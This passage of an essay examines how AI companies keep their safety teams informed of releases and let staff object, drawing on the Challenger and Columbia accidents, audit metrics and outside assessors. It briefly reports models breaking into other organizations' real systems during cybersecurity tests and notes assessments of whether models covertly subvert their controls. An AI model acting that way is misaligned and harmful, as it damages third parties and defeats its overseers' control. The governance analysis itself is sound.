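Messages written before a launch are usually better evidence than explanations given afterwards, but they can leave out people's fear. Some of Vuori and Huy's informants kept their feelings out of emails because they suspected that Nokia was reading them. Written records may therefore make a company look calmer than it was, while interviews years later reveal those feelings. Vaughan relied mainly on documents and Vuori and Huy mainly on interviews, though both studies used some of each. This difference in sources may explain some of the difference between their conclusions.

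A pattern across many releases is harder to explain away than a single case. Suppose a company finds that staff failed to report 30 of its 600 reportable releases. The safety team wanted a full review of 60 of the 570 reported releases, or about 11%. If it would also have wanted a full review of 3 of the 30 unreported ones, or 10%, staff probably just forgot to report them or didn't know the rule. If it would have wanted to review 15 of the 30, some staff may have been choosing what to hide. The company would still have to rule out a more innocent reason, such as a reporting rule that doesn't mention new and risky kinds of change.

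The little that is known about the ChatGPT launch suggests that fear did not keep ordinary employees quiet. They bet on how many users it would attract, in one account through a Slack poll, and few people would do that with something they were trying to conceal. More likely, they assumed that everyone who needed to know about the launch already did. It is unclear whether the executives who did not tell the board made the same assumption.

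### Studies of responsible-AI staff

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) studied technology company employees whose job was to bring ethical principles into product development, and found evidence of both fear and structural barriers. These employees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organized around product launches, and to express their results in the metrics that managers rewarded. Frequent reorganizations cut them off from the knowledge and relationships they needed. They also took personal risks when they raised ethical problems, especially if they came from marginalized backgrounds.

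The finding about reorganizations is the most directly relevant to release notices. A safety specialist may hear of most launches from five friendly product managers. If a reorganization moves three of them to other work, the specialist loses those sources at once, even though nobody decided to withhold information.

In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns in software work and interviewed 21. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not get their concerns resolved, because their position was precarious or the organization's incentives worked against them. They had recognized what was wrong, so their problem was closer to futility than to ignorance. The study covered far more than AI and included nonprofits, contractors and firms outside the technology industry.

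Neither study asked whether people had told a safety team about a release, and no published survey seems to have asked the staff of leading AI companies this question. Some staff do speak up, as the internal plea against Google's launch of Bard shows.

### When staff have orders to keep a secret

AI companies also have good reasons to limit what their own teams share. A competitor could save months by learning how a company trained its latest model. A thief who copies a model's files can run it without the company's safeguards, and details of an unfixed weakness help anyone who wants to exploit it. Each additional person who knows a secret might sell it or accidentally mention it to a friend. Companies can therefore restrict a sensitive project to a list of named people.

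When a project is confidential, its leader often decides who may know about it, and naturally thinks first of the people needed to finish the work. Those people may not include a safety specialist until the team wants an approval. Until then, an engineer who thinks the safety team should know about the project would have to break a rule to tell them. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a US health agency's summary of Vaughan's book, notes that knowledge at NASA was scattered and that a tendency toward secrecy within its silos made this worse.

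As with confidential register entries, the obvious remedy is to let two safety specialists into each secret project from the start. But if the company has 30 such projects and the same two specialists know about all of them, those two become prime targets for spies and competitors' recruiters. The company could instead spread the work over six specialists, with two on each project and ten projects each. That limits what any one of them can reveal, but they may fail to notice when two secret projects affect each other. The head of safety could reduce this problem by keeping a list of all 30 projects, with only a short description, a contact and a planned release date for each.

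The company's secrecy rules should also state that anyone on a project may discuss its release with the assigned safety specialists. Otherwise, cautious employees will keep quiet, and those who don't want to tell the specialists can use the rules as an excuse.

### Remedies for silence

Researchers have studied the causes of silence much more than the remedies. Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan ran a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one of employees in many industries. They found that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* reports that the effect was significantly weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input. An experiment is better evidence of a cause than an interview, but this one doesn't show whether a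 company can teach its managers to be more open, or whether product managers would then write to another department.

Nokia did try to change how its leaders talked to each other. Aalto University's *Nokia had to weed out a culture of fear* describes later research by Vuori and Huy, based on 120 interviews. They credit the board with rebuilding trust by enforcing new norms for its conversations with top managers and by asking for many strategic options instead of one. But Nokia also replaced its chief executive and left the phone business, so it is hard to say how much the new norms contributed. The norms were also for the board and top managers, and may not work as well for a product manager with a small launch.

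Some measures take little enough effort to try without better evidence. The launch form can name the safety contact and give examples of what to report, which helps people who don't know whom to tell or what to mention. The safety team can address the belief that reporting is pointless by replying to notices, even if only to say that it needs nothing further, and by telling product teams when a notice led to a change. A company with 40 product teams could first try these measures with 20 of them, chosen at random, and see whether they report more than the others.

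Fear will probably take longer to reduce, because staff judge a company by what happens to their colleagues. If a manager realizes on launch day that they forgot to notify the safety team and admits it, they should get a quick review and no reprimand. Other managers will hear about it and have less reason to fear admitting the same mistake.

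## Letting staff object before a launch

A safety team that learns of a release early enough to act may conclude that the launch is a mistake. Its objection then has to reach whoever makes the decision, and colleagues can block it without meaning any harm. One manager may think the question is settled, and another may leave the objection out of a summary. Both happened at NASA before the Challenger launch in January 1986, and investigators took sworn testimony from nearly everyone involved.

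### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructs the previous evening almost hour by hour.

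Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that the cold would harden the O-rings and slow their sealing. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, compared using a hardened O-ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. That night 34 people from Thiokol and NASA joined a teleconference. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight. On that flight, a year before, an unusual amount of hot gas had leaked past the first seal.

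NASA's booster managers objected strongly to Thiokol's advice against launching. George Hardy, of the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, said he was appalled but would not launch against that advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project, thought Thiokol was inventing a launch rule on the eve of a launch. They had some grounds for doubt, because gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly, when asked to put numbers on his concern, said he couldn't.

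Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to confer in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that they weren't getting through. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then called for a management decision and asked Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the decision. "I was never asked nor polled," Boisjoly testified. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's boss, asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

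Lund realized only days later that the engineers had tried that evening to prove the boosters weren't ready, when normally Thiokol had to satisfy NASA that they were. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that the engineers could never have proved that the seals would fail, because five of the joints held even on Challenger's last flight.

Boisjoly told the commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer and then decide, and he did not think he should have had a veto.

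### What the senior officials never heard

The officials who could have stopped the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers opposed it. Reinartz decided not to pass the matter up. Late that night he and Mulloy phoned Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle program manager, about bad weather where ships would recover the boosters, but they did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy thought the seals were an issue for his own level and had been resolved there. At about 5 a.m. he told the director of Marshall that Thiokol had raised a concern and that the discussion had ended in favour of launching. The director was not in the chain of launch decisions and told nobody else.

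Aldrich and three other senior officials, including the launch director, testified that they had not known of the objections. The launch director said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. Hindsight may have influenced his answer, but the commission also thought it "highly unlikely" that fully informed officials would have launched.

NASA's safety staff took no part in the decision to launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found, in a chapter titled "The Silent Safety Program", that nobody had thought to invite a safety representative to the teleconference, and that none sat on the team that made the key decisions during the countdown. An invitation might not have been enough, because Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the head of science and engineering, whose deputy was Hardy. A safety engineer who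 backed Thiokol that night would have had to contradict the second most senior person in their own department.

### Asking each function for a yes or a no

A company can require that someone from the safety team attend any meeting that decides on a launch, so that their presence doesn't depend on anyone remembering to invite them. The rule has to cover the conversation where people actually decide. At Thiokol, before the Challenger launch, that was a private half-hour discussion, after the engineers had stopped talking. Attendance becomes a formality if the safety team sends whoever is free, or if the documents arrive ten minutes before the meeting. The company can prevent the worst of this by treating a decision as invalid unless a safety specialist who had read the test results was present for it.

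The person chairing the meeting should then ask each function in turn, by name, whether to launch. Reinartz put his question to everyone at once and took silence for agreement. A vague answer can be as misleading as silence, and General Donald Kutyna, another commissioner, remarked that "maybe" isn't an answer at such conferences. On the morning of the launch, engineers at Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, were worried that ice on the pad might damage it. A Rockwell vice president told NASA that the company could not assure that it was safe to fly. Rockwell's managers believed they had advised against launching, but NASA's managers took this as a caution. The ice did not cause the accident, but the commission found Rockwell's position ambiguous.

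Here is how the poll might look for the feature that lets users hear a chatbot's answers in a voice of their choice:

| Function | Who answers | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Lead engineer | Yes | Two weeks of staff use without a fault |
| Safety | Specialist who ran the tests | No | Imitated a private person's voice in 6 of 50 attempts |
| Legal | Company lawyer | Yes, once the names of celebrities are blocked | Checked only the use of famous voices |
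| Support | Support manager | No answer | On leave, and the deputy has not replied |

If engineering agrees to a launch, another team agrees with conditions, and a third doesn't reply, only engineering has agreed. A conditional yes should count as a no until the condition is met, and a missing answer should count as a no until someone replies. The specialist who ran the safety tests should give the safety team's answer, because a manager may soften the result, as Robert Lund did when he spoke for his engineers before the Challenger launch.

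Polls easily become a formality. After nine people say yes, the tenth will find it hard to say no, particularly if the vice president spoke first. Collecting the answers in writing before the meeting avoids most of this pressure. Polls also go out of date. NASA polled its launch team at lunchtime on 27 January and heard no concerns about the boosters, but the team did not discuss the severe cold until its next meeting, at 2 p.m.

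### Written dissent and a way past the manager

Staff who object to a launch and are overruled should be able to record their reasons in their own words, next to the approval. Before the Challenger launch, the director of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center saw a recommendation signed by a Thiokol manager and heard that the matter was resolved. If the recommendation had included a page by Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's engineers, he would have learned that the engineers had not changed their minds.

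Written dissent loses its value if people use it mainly to protect themselves. An engineer who attaches the same two paragraphs of caution to every launch can point to a warning whenever something goes wrong, but colleagues will soon stop reading the warnings. Anyone who objects should therefore have to name the harm they expect and give evidence for it, and the person who approves the launch should have to respond to that evidence rather than just write "Noted."

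A written objection can still get stuck with a manager who thinks it unimportant, as Thiokol's did with Reinartz. Staff need someone else to write to, outside the product team and with no launch date to meet. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing for a delay after the teleconference, but he had no recognized route to Aldrich that night. NASA's managers told him that it was not his concern and they would pass his points on. According to the Online Ethics Center, he learned at the launch that Reinartz had not passed on the engineers' concerns, and he later told the commission about the teleconference.

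Employees who think it wrong to bypass their boss may never take an objection directly to a senior person, even when they are allowed to. The arrangement also fails if the senior person forwards the complaint to the manager it is about and asks them to look into it. The head of safety could make contact more ordinary by phoning a randomly chosen engineer on each major launch and asking what worries them, so that the engineer can answer a question without feeling they are going behind anyone's back.

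Anonymous reporting helps people who fear for their jobs, but it works less well for objecting to a launch than for reporting fraud. If only four engineers know about a defect, their manager can probably guess who reported it. The safety team will also want to ask how to reproduce the problem, so the system needs to let the team exchange messages with the sender without learning their name. A hotline run by the legal department may take up to five working days to acknowledge a message, which is too slow if the launch is that week. The form should ask for the launch date and alert the person on call in safety if the launch is less than a week away.

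### What went wrong again on Columbia

NASA changed a lot after Challenger, but on 1 February 2003 it lost the shuttle Columbia and seven more astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during the launch 16 days earlier. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing from military satellites or telescopes. Mission managers dropped the request after finding no one with a formal requirement for the images. Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, drafted an email describing the refusal as wrong and bordering on irresponsible, but did not send it because he did not want to bypass the chain of command. As in 1986, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, which they couldn't do without the images.

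According to *The Accident's Organizational Causes*, a chapter of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's August 2003 report, NASA had told investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem". The Board found that this was not true in practice. It also concluded, in a passage quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, that "a silent safety program" and schedule pressure had both returned by the eve of the accident. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the Board's list of signals that were missing in both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, including "concerns not voiced" and information dropped from briefings.

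NASA officials rejected the comparison with Challenger, arguing that even lower-level employees could now raise concerns during preflight reviews and halt the launch, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Investigators find 'echoes' of previous shuttle disaster*. They may have been right about those reviews, but Rocha's concern arose after the launch, when managers were no longer asking each person for objections. AI companies could easily make the same mistake of asking for objections only before a launch, since many of a model's problems appear once people are using it. Staff need to be able to object to keeping a release live as well as to launching it.

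### Technical authority and formal dissent

The Board recommended that NASA set up an independent technical authority, with its own budget and no responsibility for cost or schedule. The authority would control the technical requirements and decide whether to grant each waiver, which is permission to fly without meeting a requirement. Before Challenger, Mulloy imposed a launch constraint because of O-ring damage and then waived it for six flights in a row, and neither Aldrich nor the official above him knew. If someone else has to grant the waiver, a project manager can't set aside an inconvenient rule without anyone else knowing.

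NASA now has technical authorities for engineering, for safety and mission assurance, and for health and medicine. The people in these roles work alongside a project but answer to a separate chain of managers. If they disagree with the project manager, the disagreement goes up both chains. Before a flight, the project, the contractors and these authorities meet for a readiness review, where each has to state a position.

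Staff can also object through a formal dissent process like NASA's. A NASA employee may accept a decision, disagree but support it, or lodge a formal dissent. If they dissent, the two sides jointly write down the facts they agree on, their positions, their reasons and their recommendations, and present this to the next level of management. A dissenter who is unhappy with the answer can ask for the question to go higher, eventually to the head of NASA. Writing the document jointly makes it harder for a manager to misdescribe the objection, or for the objector to misstate the other side's case.

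NASA tried out its new arrangements on the first flights after Columbia. An independent group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the Board's 15 recommendations for returning to flight, BTW Media reports. The shuttle Discovery flew in July 2005 and shed another large piece of foam. Before the next flight, in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its chief safety officer both answered "no-go" at the readiness review because of the foam. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, decided to launch anyway. Neither officer took the matter further, because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The shuttle landed safely, which doesn't show that Griffin was right about the odds. But he knew who disagreed with him and why when he made the decision, and Aldrich had not known this in 1986.

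NASA's experience with Boeing's Starliner capsule is more mixed. Several thrusters failed as the capsule carried two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Boeing was confident that the capsule could bring them home, but some NASA engineers were not. NASA's leaders heard both sides, and in August they sided with the engineers and decided to return the capsule empty. It landed safely, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX spacecraft the following March.

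But NASA's own investigation, published in February 2026, put the flight in the agency's most serious class of mishap and blamed leadership and decision-making as well as hardware. It also found that disagreements over the astronauts' return had led to unprofessional behaviour. A dissent process can evidently work in an unpleasant atmosphere, though it is impossible to know how many people stayed out of the argument because of that atmosphere.

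### Objecting at an AI company

AI companies have published much less than NASA about how staff can object to a launch. Most of what is public concerns whistleblowing, the reporting of wrongdoing or danger. OpenAI has an anonymous hotline and a published policy on raising concerns. Anthropic's October 2024 scaling policy let staff anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer about possible breaches of the policy. Channels like these work best when somebody has broken a rule, and are a poor fit for an engineer who thinks a release is a bad idea even though it followed every rule.

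OpenAI's exit agreements used to bar former employees from criticizing the company and threaten them with the loss of shares that could be worth millions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI safety teams lost at least seven researchers in recent months*, which cites reporting by Vox. OpenAI did not dispute that the clauses existed, but said it had never cancelled the shares of anyone who refused to sign. Days after the report appeared in May 2024, the company dropped the terms and released most former employees from them. The next month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published a letter complaining that confidentiality agreements still kept them from voicing concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories offered few details.

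These terms restricted what people could tell the public, so they did not prevent anyone from opposing a launch inside the company. They may still have discouraged some objections there, because an employee with much of their savings in company shares has reason to avoid a quarrel that might end in their leaving.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI in force since January 2026, protects employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the most serious safety risks. Developers may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate, if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly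 updates to anyone who uses it, and share the reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

The channel required by SB 53 can't replace a procedure for objecting to launches. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer who thought a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would probably qualify to use the channel, but one who objected to a voice feature because it imitates private people almost certainly would not. Nor would a designer or product manager whose job has nothing to do with safety risks, though they might know about the problem first. A monthly update is also far too slow for a company that launches something every week.

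KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to offer AI erotica in ChatGPT. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The timing doesn't establish why she was fired, and neither account has been tested publicly, but her colleagues may still have concluded that she was fired for objecting.

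### The three dismissals in autumn 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, around the end of September 2026. The dispute is about outside contacts and access to information, and none of the three has claimed that OpenAI fired them for opposing a launch.

In its first statement, on 1 October, OpenAI said the three researchers it had dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). When the researchers published their letter a week later, the company replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of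 misconduct but gave no specifics, and it did not link the dismissals to the Hugging Face investigation or to METR (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the investigation, and says the company told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. Balesni was working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion piece by supporters of whistleblowers, he says OpenAI told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. Korbak and colleagues write in the letter that she had asked the IT department to remove that access, that it failed to do so,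 and that she accidentally opened a sensitive message and reported it within minutes. All three researchers deny leaking a story about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether the three broke the rules. OpenAI wrote that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports. According to the letter, the company was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on, and Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing confidential matters or the employees' private affairs. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing that evidence or the text of the policies.

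A similar argument arose in 2024, when OpenAI fired two researchers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, over alleged leaks (The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*). Aschenbrenner said that his outside discussions were within the company's norms and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed this, according to thezvi's *OpenAI #8*.

Korbak and colleagues say their dismissal has made people at OpenAI afraid to speak. They are interested parties, and no survey of the staff is public. But the effect they describe is plausible even if OpenAI had good reasons to dismiss them. Employees who see colleagues escorted out, and can't find out which rule those colleagues broke, will avoid anything that might resemble the offense, which could include sending the safety team a frank message about a confidential release.

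Their letter asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organizations. That seems a reasonable request whoever is right about the dismissals, and a company could do the same for objections by listing whom an employee may tell about an unreleased product without asking first. SB 53 doesn't settle this, since it doesn't protect disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR. The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR as one of four outside groups that will work inside the company.

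### Could one objector stall every release?

Product managers worry that somebody in a large company will object to almost anything, so a launch that waits for unanimous agreement may never happen.

If every objection were a veto, even infrequent objections could block most releases. Suppose 30 people may object to a release, and each independently objects to one release in twenty. The chance that at least one of them objects is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%, so roughly four releases in five would be blocked.

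An objector needs much less than a veto. Boisjoly asked for none, and the chief engineer in 2006 accepted that Griffin could overrule him. A company can promise that the person who decides will hear the objection and answer it in writing before the launch, and still let that person go ahead. The procedure could be as follows:

1. The employee writes up to half a page on the harm they expect, the evidence, and what would change their mind.
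2. The launch tool holds the release for at most one working day and sends the objection to the person who approves it and to the head of safety.
3. That person changes the release, delays it or goes ahead, and gives a written reason that deals with the evidence.
4. An employee who still disagrees can appeal once, to a named executive who has no stake in the launch date. The release stays on hold during the appeal only if the harm would be hard to reverse.

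With the same 30 people, a release would attract 1.5 objections on average. If the company completes 10 full reviews a month and each objection takes two hours to discuss and answer, the total is 30 hours a month. That is a real burden, but a modest one compared with a delayed product or a bad launch. In practice, objections would also cluster on the few releases that worry many people, and one reply can answer several.

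Some people will abuse the procedure. An employee who dislikes a product on principle could file the same complaint at every update and delay each one by a day. The head of safety should be able to lift the hold if an objection only repeats one that someone has already answered, but the objection should stay on record. Objections should never delay urgent fixes or withdrawals.

The company also has to decide who must prove what. It can hold both sides to the standard it set before testing, for instance that the voice feature imitates a private person in fewer than 1 of 200 attempts. "Nobody has tested this in Spanish" is then a valid objection, and the product team has to run the test or explain to the person who approves the launch why the test isn't needed. If the product team had to prove that nothing can go wrong, it would never launch anything, and if objectors had to show that a release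 will do harm, most objections would fail as Lund's did, because the decisive evidence doesn't exist yet.

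## Testing whether the safety team is in fact informed

Safety specialists can still learn of launches from the news even when their company has a reporting rule, a release register and a procedure for objections. OpenAI's outside directors found such a gap by accident in 2022. To look for these gaps, someone has to compare the company's records with evidence that the product teams did not write.

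The head of safety can run a rough test in an afternoon by picking ten features that users can reach today and asking the specialists when and from whom they first heard of each one. If they heard about three of the ten from customer complaints, or are only now hearing about them, the system isn't working, regardless of the written procedure. Ten is a small sample and people misremember, so a company that wants to know whether it is improving also needs to count how often the specialists hear about features late.

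### Five measures and how people can game them

| Measure | How to calculate it | How people can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Releases entered in the register before any user had access, divided by all known releases | Enter a release minutes before launch, or leave doubtful changes out of the count |
| Median lead time | The middle value of all lead times, in working days | Open vague entries months ahead |
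| Outside discoveries | Releases that the safety team first heard of from users, the press or a chance remark | Stop looking, or tip off a specialist on launch day |
| Overrides | The number of overrides in the approval records | Press the reviewer to approve, or record the override as an exemption |
| Fast-track reviews | Fast-track reviews divided by all reviews | Postpone the tests without recording it |

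If the company takes its count of "all known releases" from the register, its coverage score measures only how many entries were late. A release that nobody entered does not lower the score.

The company should report the share of releases that had less than the minimum notice as well as the median, because a median can hide the worst cases. If five releases have 15 working days' notice and four have none, the median is 15 days. The company should count notice only from the day the entry has enough detail for a specialist to plan a test, so an entry such as "Improvements to voice, spring" would not count.

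The number of outside discoveries is the hardest to interpret, because a rise may be good news. A safety team that starts reading the company's changelogs (published lists of changes to a product) will find releases it would previously have missed, while a count of zero may mean that nobody looked. The number is useful only if the team searches the same way every quarter, and nobody should get a bonus for keeping the number low.

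To check the count of overrides, an auditor can privately ask reviewers whether anyone pressured them to change a decision. For fast-track reviews, the auditor can compare test dates with launch dates, and can check a few releases labeled "urgent fixes" to see whether they included non-urgent new features.

### Estimating how many releases nobody reported

A company can estimate how complete its register is with capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They net some fish, mark them and put them back, then net a second batch. If half of the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. The company can treat its register as the first catch and an independent search as the second.

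The figures here are an illustration. Over one quarter, the register lists 120 releases. An analyst who hasn't seen the register searches the server logs and the public changelogs, and finds 100 releases. Ninety releases appear on both lists, so the register contains 90% of what the search found. If it also contains 90% of all releases, the total is:

120 × 100 / 90 ≈ 133

The register therefore missed about 13 releases, ten that the analyst has already found and about three that are on neither list. Chance alone could put the estimated total off by about four either way, but the true total is at least 130, because the two lists together contain 130 different releases.

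Suppose staff made 114 of the register's 120 entries before the launch. Coverage is then 95% against the register and about 86% against the estimated total of 133.

The method assumes that releases on the register are no easier to find in the search than the others. Quiet releases break this assumption. A large launch gets a register entry, a note in the changelog and a jump in traffic, while a late-night edit to a system prompt may leave none of these traces. Suppose staff made 20 such edits during the quarter and neither list contains any of them. The formula still gives 133, because it uses only the figures 120, 100 and 90. But the true total is about 153, and the register missed about 33 releases instead of the estimated 13. The company should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum.

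The estimate is worse still if staff write the changelog by copying from the register, because the two will match almost perfectly and the company will conclude that it misses nothing.

The estimate can also be too high, because the analyst may count a release as missing when the register lists it under its code name. If five of the ten unmatched releases were actually on the register, the overlap is 95 and the estimate falls to 126. Somebody has to check the mismatches by hand, which is worth doing anyway because the company can then ask the managers of the missing releases why they didn't report them.

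To help catch unannounced changes, software can compute a fingerprint of the live system prompts, filters and tool lists every hour and flag any change that has no register entry. Complaints to the support team are also useful, since users often notice these changes.

Anthropic had a similar experience when it looked for security incidents. In July 2026 it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems belonging to other organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which staff found in August while assembling material for METR. They probably found the gap because they were collecting transcripts for a different purpose. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had its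 model Claude examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

### Internal audit

Neither the product teams nor the safety team should run these checks alone. If one of its specialists ignored three notices in a busy week, the safety team has some incentive to believe that it never received them.

Many large companies have an internal audit function for this kind of work. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) defines it as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, control and governance processes are adequate and effective. The team is independent of senior management and reports to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. A review by the head of safety would not meet this definition, although people also use "internal audit" loosely for any check a company makes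 on itself.

Schuett places internal audit within the Three Lines Model, a common way of dividing responsibility for risk. At an AI company, the product teams would be the first line, because they ship the product and have to manage its risks. The safety team would be the second line, which gives the product teams expert help and challenges them. Internal audit would be the third line and tell the board whether the other two are doing their jobs.

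*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes three areas an internal audit team could examine. The team could check models, for example whether a test for dangerous capabilities is valid; the systems around them, such as access controls and logging; or governance, which includes release gates, the routes by which staff pass concerns upwards, and overrides. Whether the safety team hears about releases is mostly a governance question, but the auditors need system logs to answer it. If they see only policies and organization charts, they can confirm little more than that a procedure exists.

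An audit of release notices could start from both the register and the servers. To find wrong entries, the auditors take 20 register entries and check whether the version on the servers is the one the reviewer approved. To find releases that nobody entered, they pick 30 live features at random from the servers and look for their register entries. If all 30 have an entry, the auditors can be 95% confident that no more than about one live feature in ten lacks one. A sample of 30 is therefore likely to reveal a register that is missing many releases, but it is too small to show that almost none are missing.

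Schuett names three weaknesses of internal audit: it adds friction, senior managers can capture it, and its value depends on whether individual auditors can recognize a bad practice. The last may matter most at an AI company, since an auditor hired from a bank could be satisfied with a tidy register and not think to ask who can edit the system prompt. Schuett also cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but it is far from certain that the results carry over to AI companies.

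Gomez and colleagues also describe trade-offs in designing audits. Auditors who can read code and logs give better assurance, but their access means more people could leak secrets. An outside firm is more independent than employees but increases the security risk. Frequent audits stay relevant but interrupt the staff being audited.

Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as cheap and unlikely to go out of date quickly, because they expect decision structures to change seldom. That looks optimistic. After OpenAI's reorganization in the summer of 2026, an audit from that spring would have described reporting lines that no longer existed. A yearly audit with a monthly comparison of the register and the logs would suit a company like that better. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that anyone was auditing AI developers' company-wide governance.

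### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Since the autumn of 2026, both companies have let outside researchers work inside them. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outsiders access like an employee's. The team would, among other things, verify "adherence to safety practices and commitments" (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). That wording could cover a company's own rules on telling its safety team about releases.

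Anthropic announced in October that it had begun to give METR this access. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff now have it and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. Anthropic can require the staff to remove some sensitive details, and it supplies their equipment and workspace, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what it understands itself.

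People with that sort of access could probably find out when a safety specialist first heard of a release. METR's published work from Anthropic does not yet answer this question, because its assessments have been about how risky the models are and how much they speed up research.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of each assessment:

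| Assessor | Subject |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, using the internal workings of models |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a test of its monitoring |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

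None of these covers release decisions. Apollo Research comes nearest, because one of the claims it will assess is that models have not tried to subvert their controls during internal use. To assess that claim properly, its staff will need to know which models OpenAI's employees are using and since when. Apollo Research has six people and four months for the whole pilot, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It had argued in September that many risks depend on a company's procedures, for example on whether its monitors cover every deployment.

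The terms would make it hard for the assessors to pursue a missed notice. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo Research assessor that the safety team never heard about a launch. If the engineer is not on the list of approved contacts, the assessor has to bring in OpenAI before discussing the matter in substance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research also can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently, but it may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

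Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack. The lack of Slack access is a serious gap when checking whether the safety team was notified of a release, because the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo began on Slack, according to Keach Hagey.

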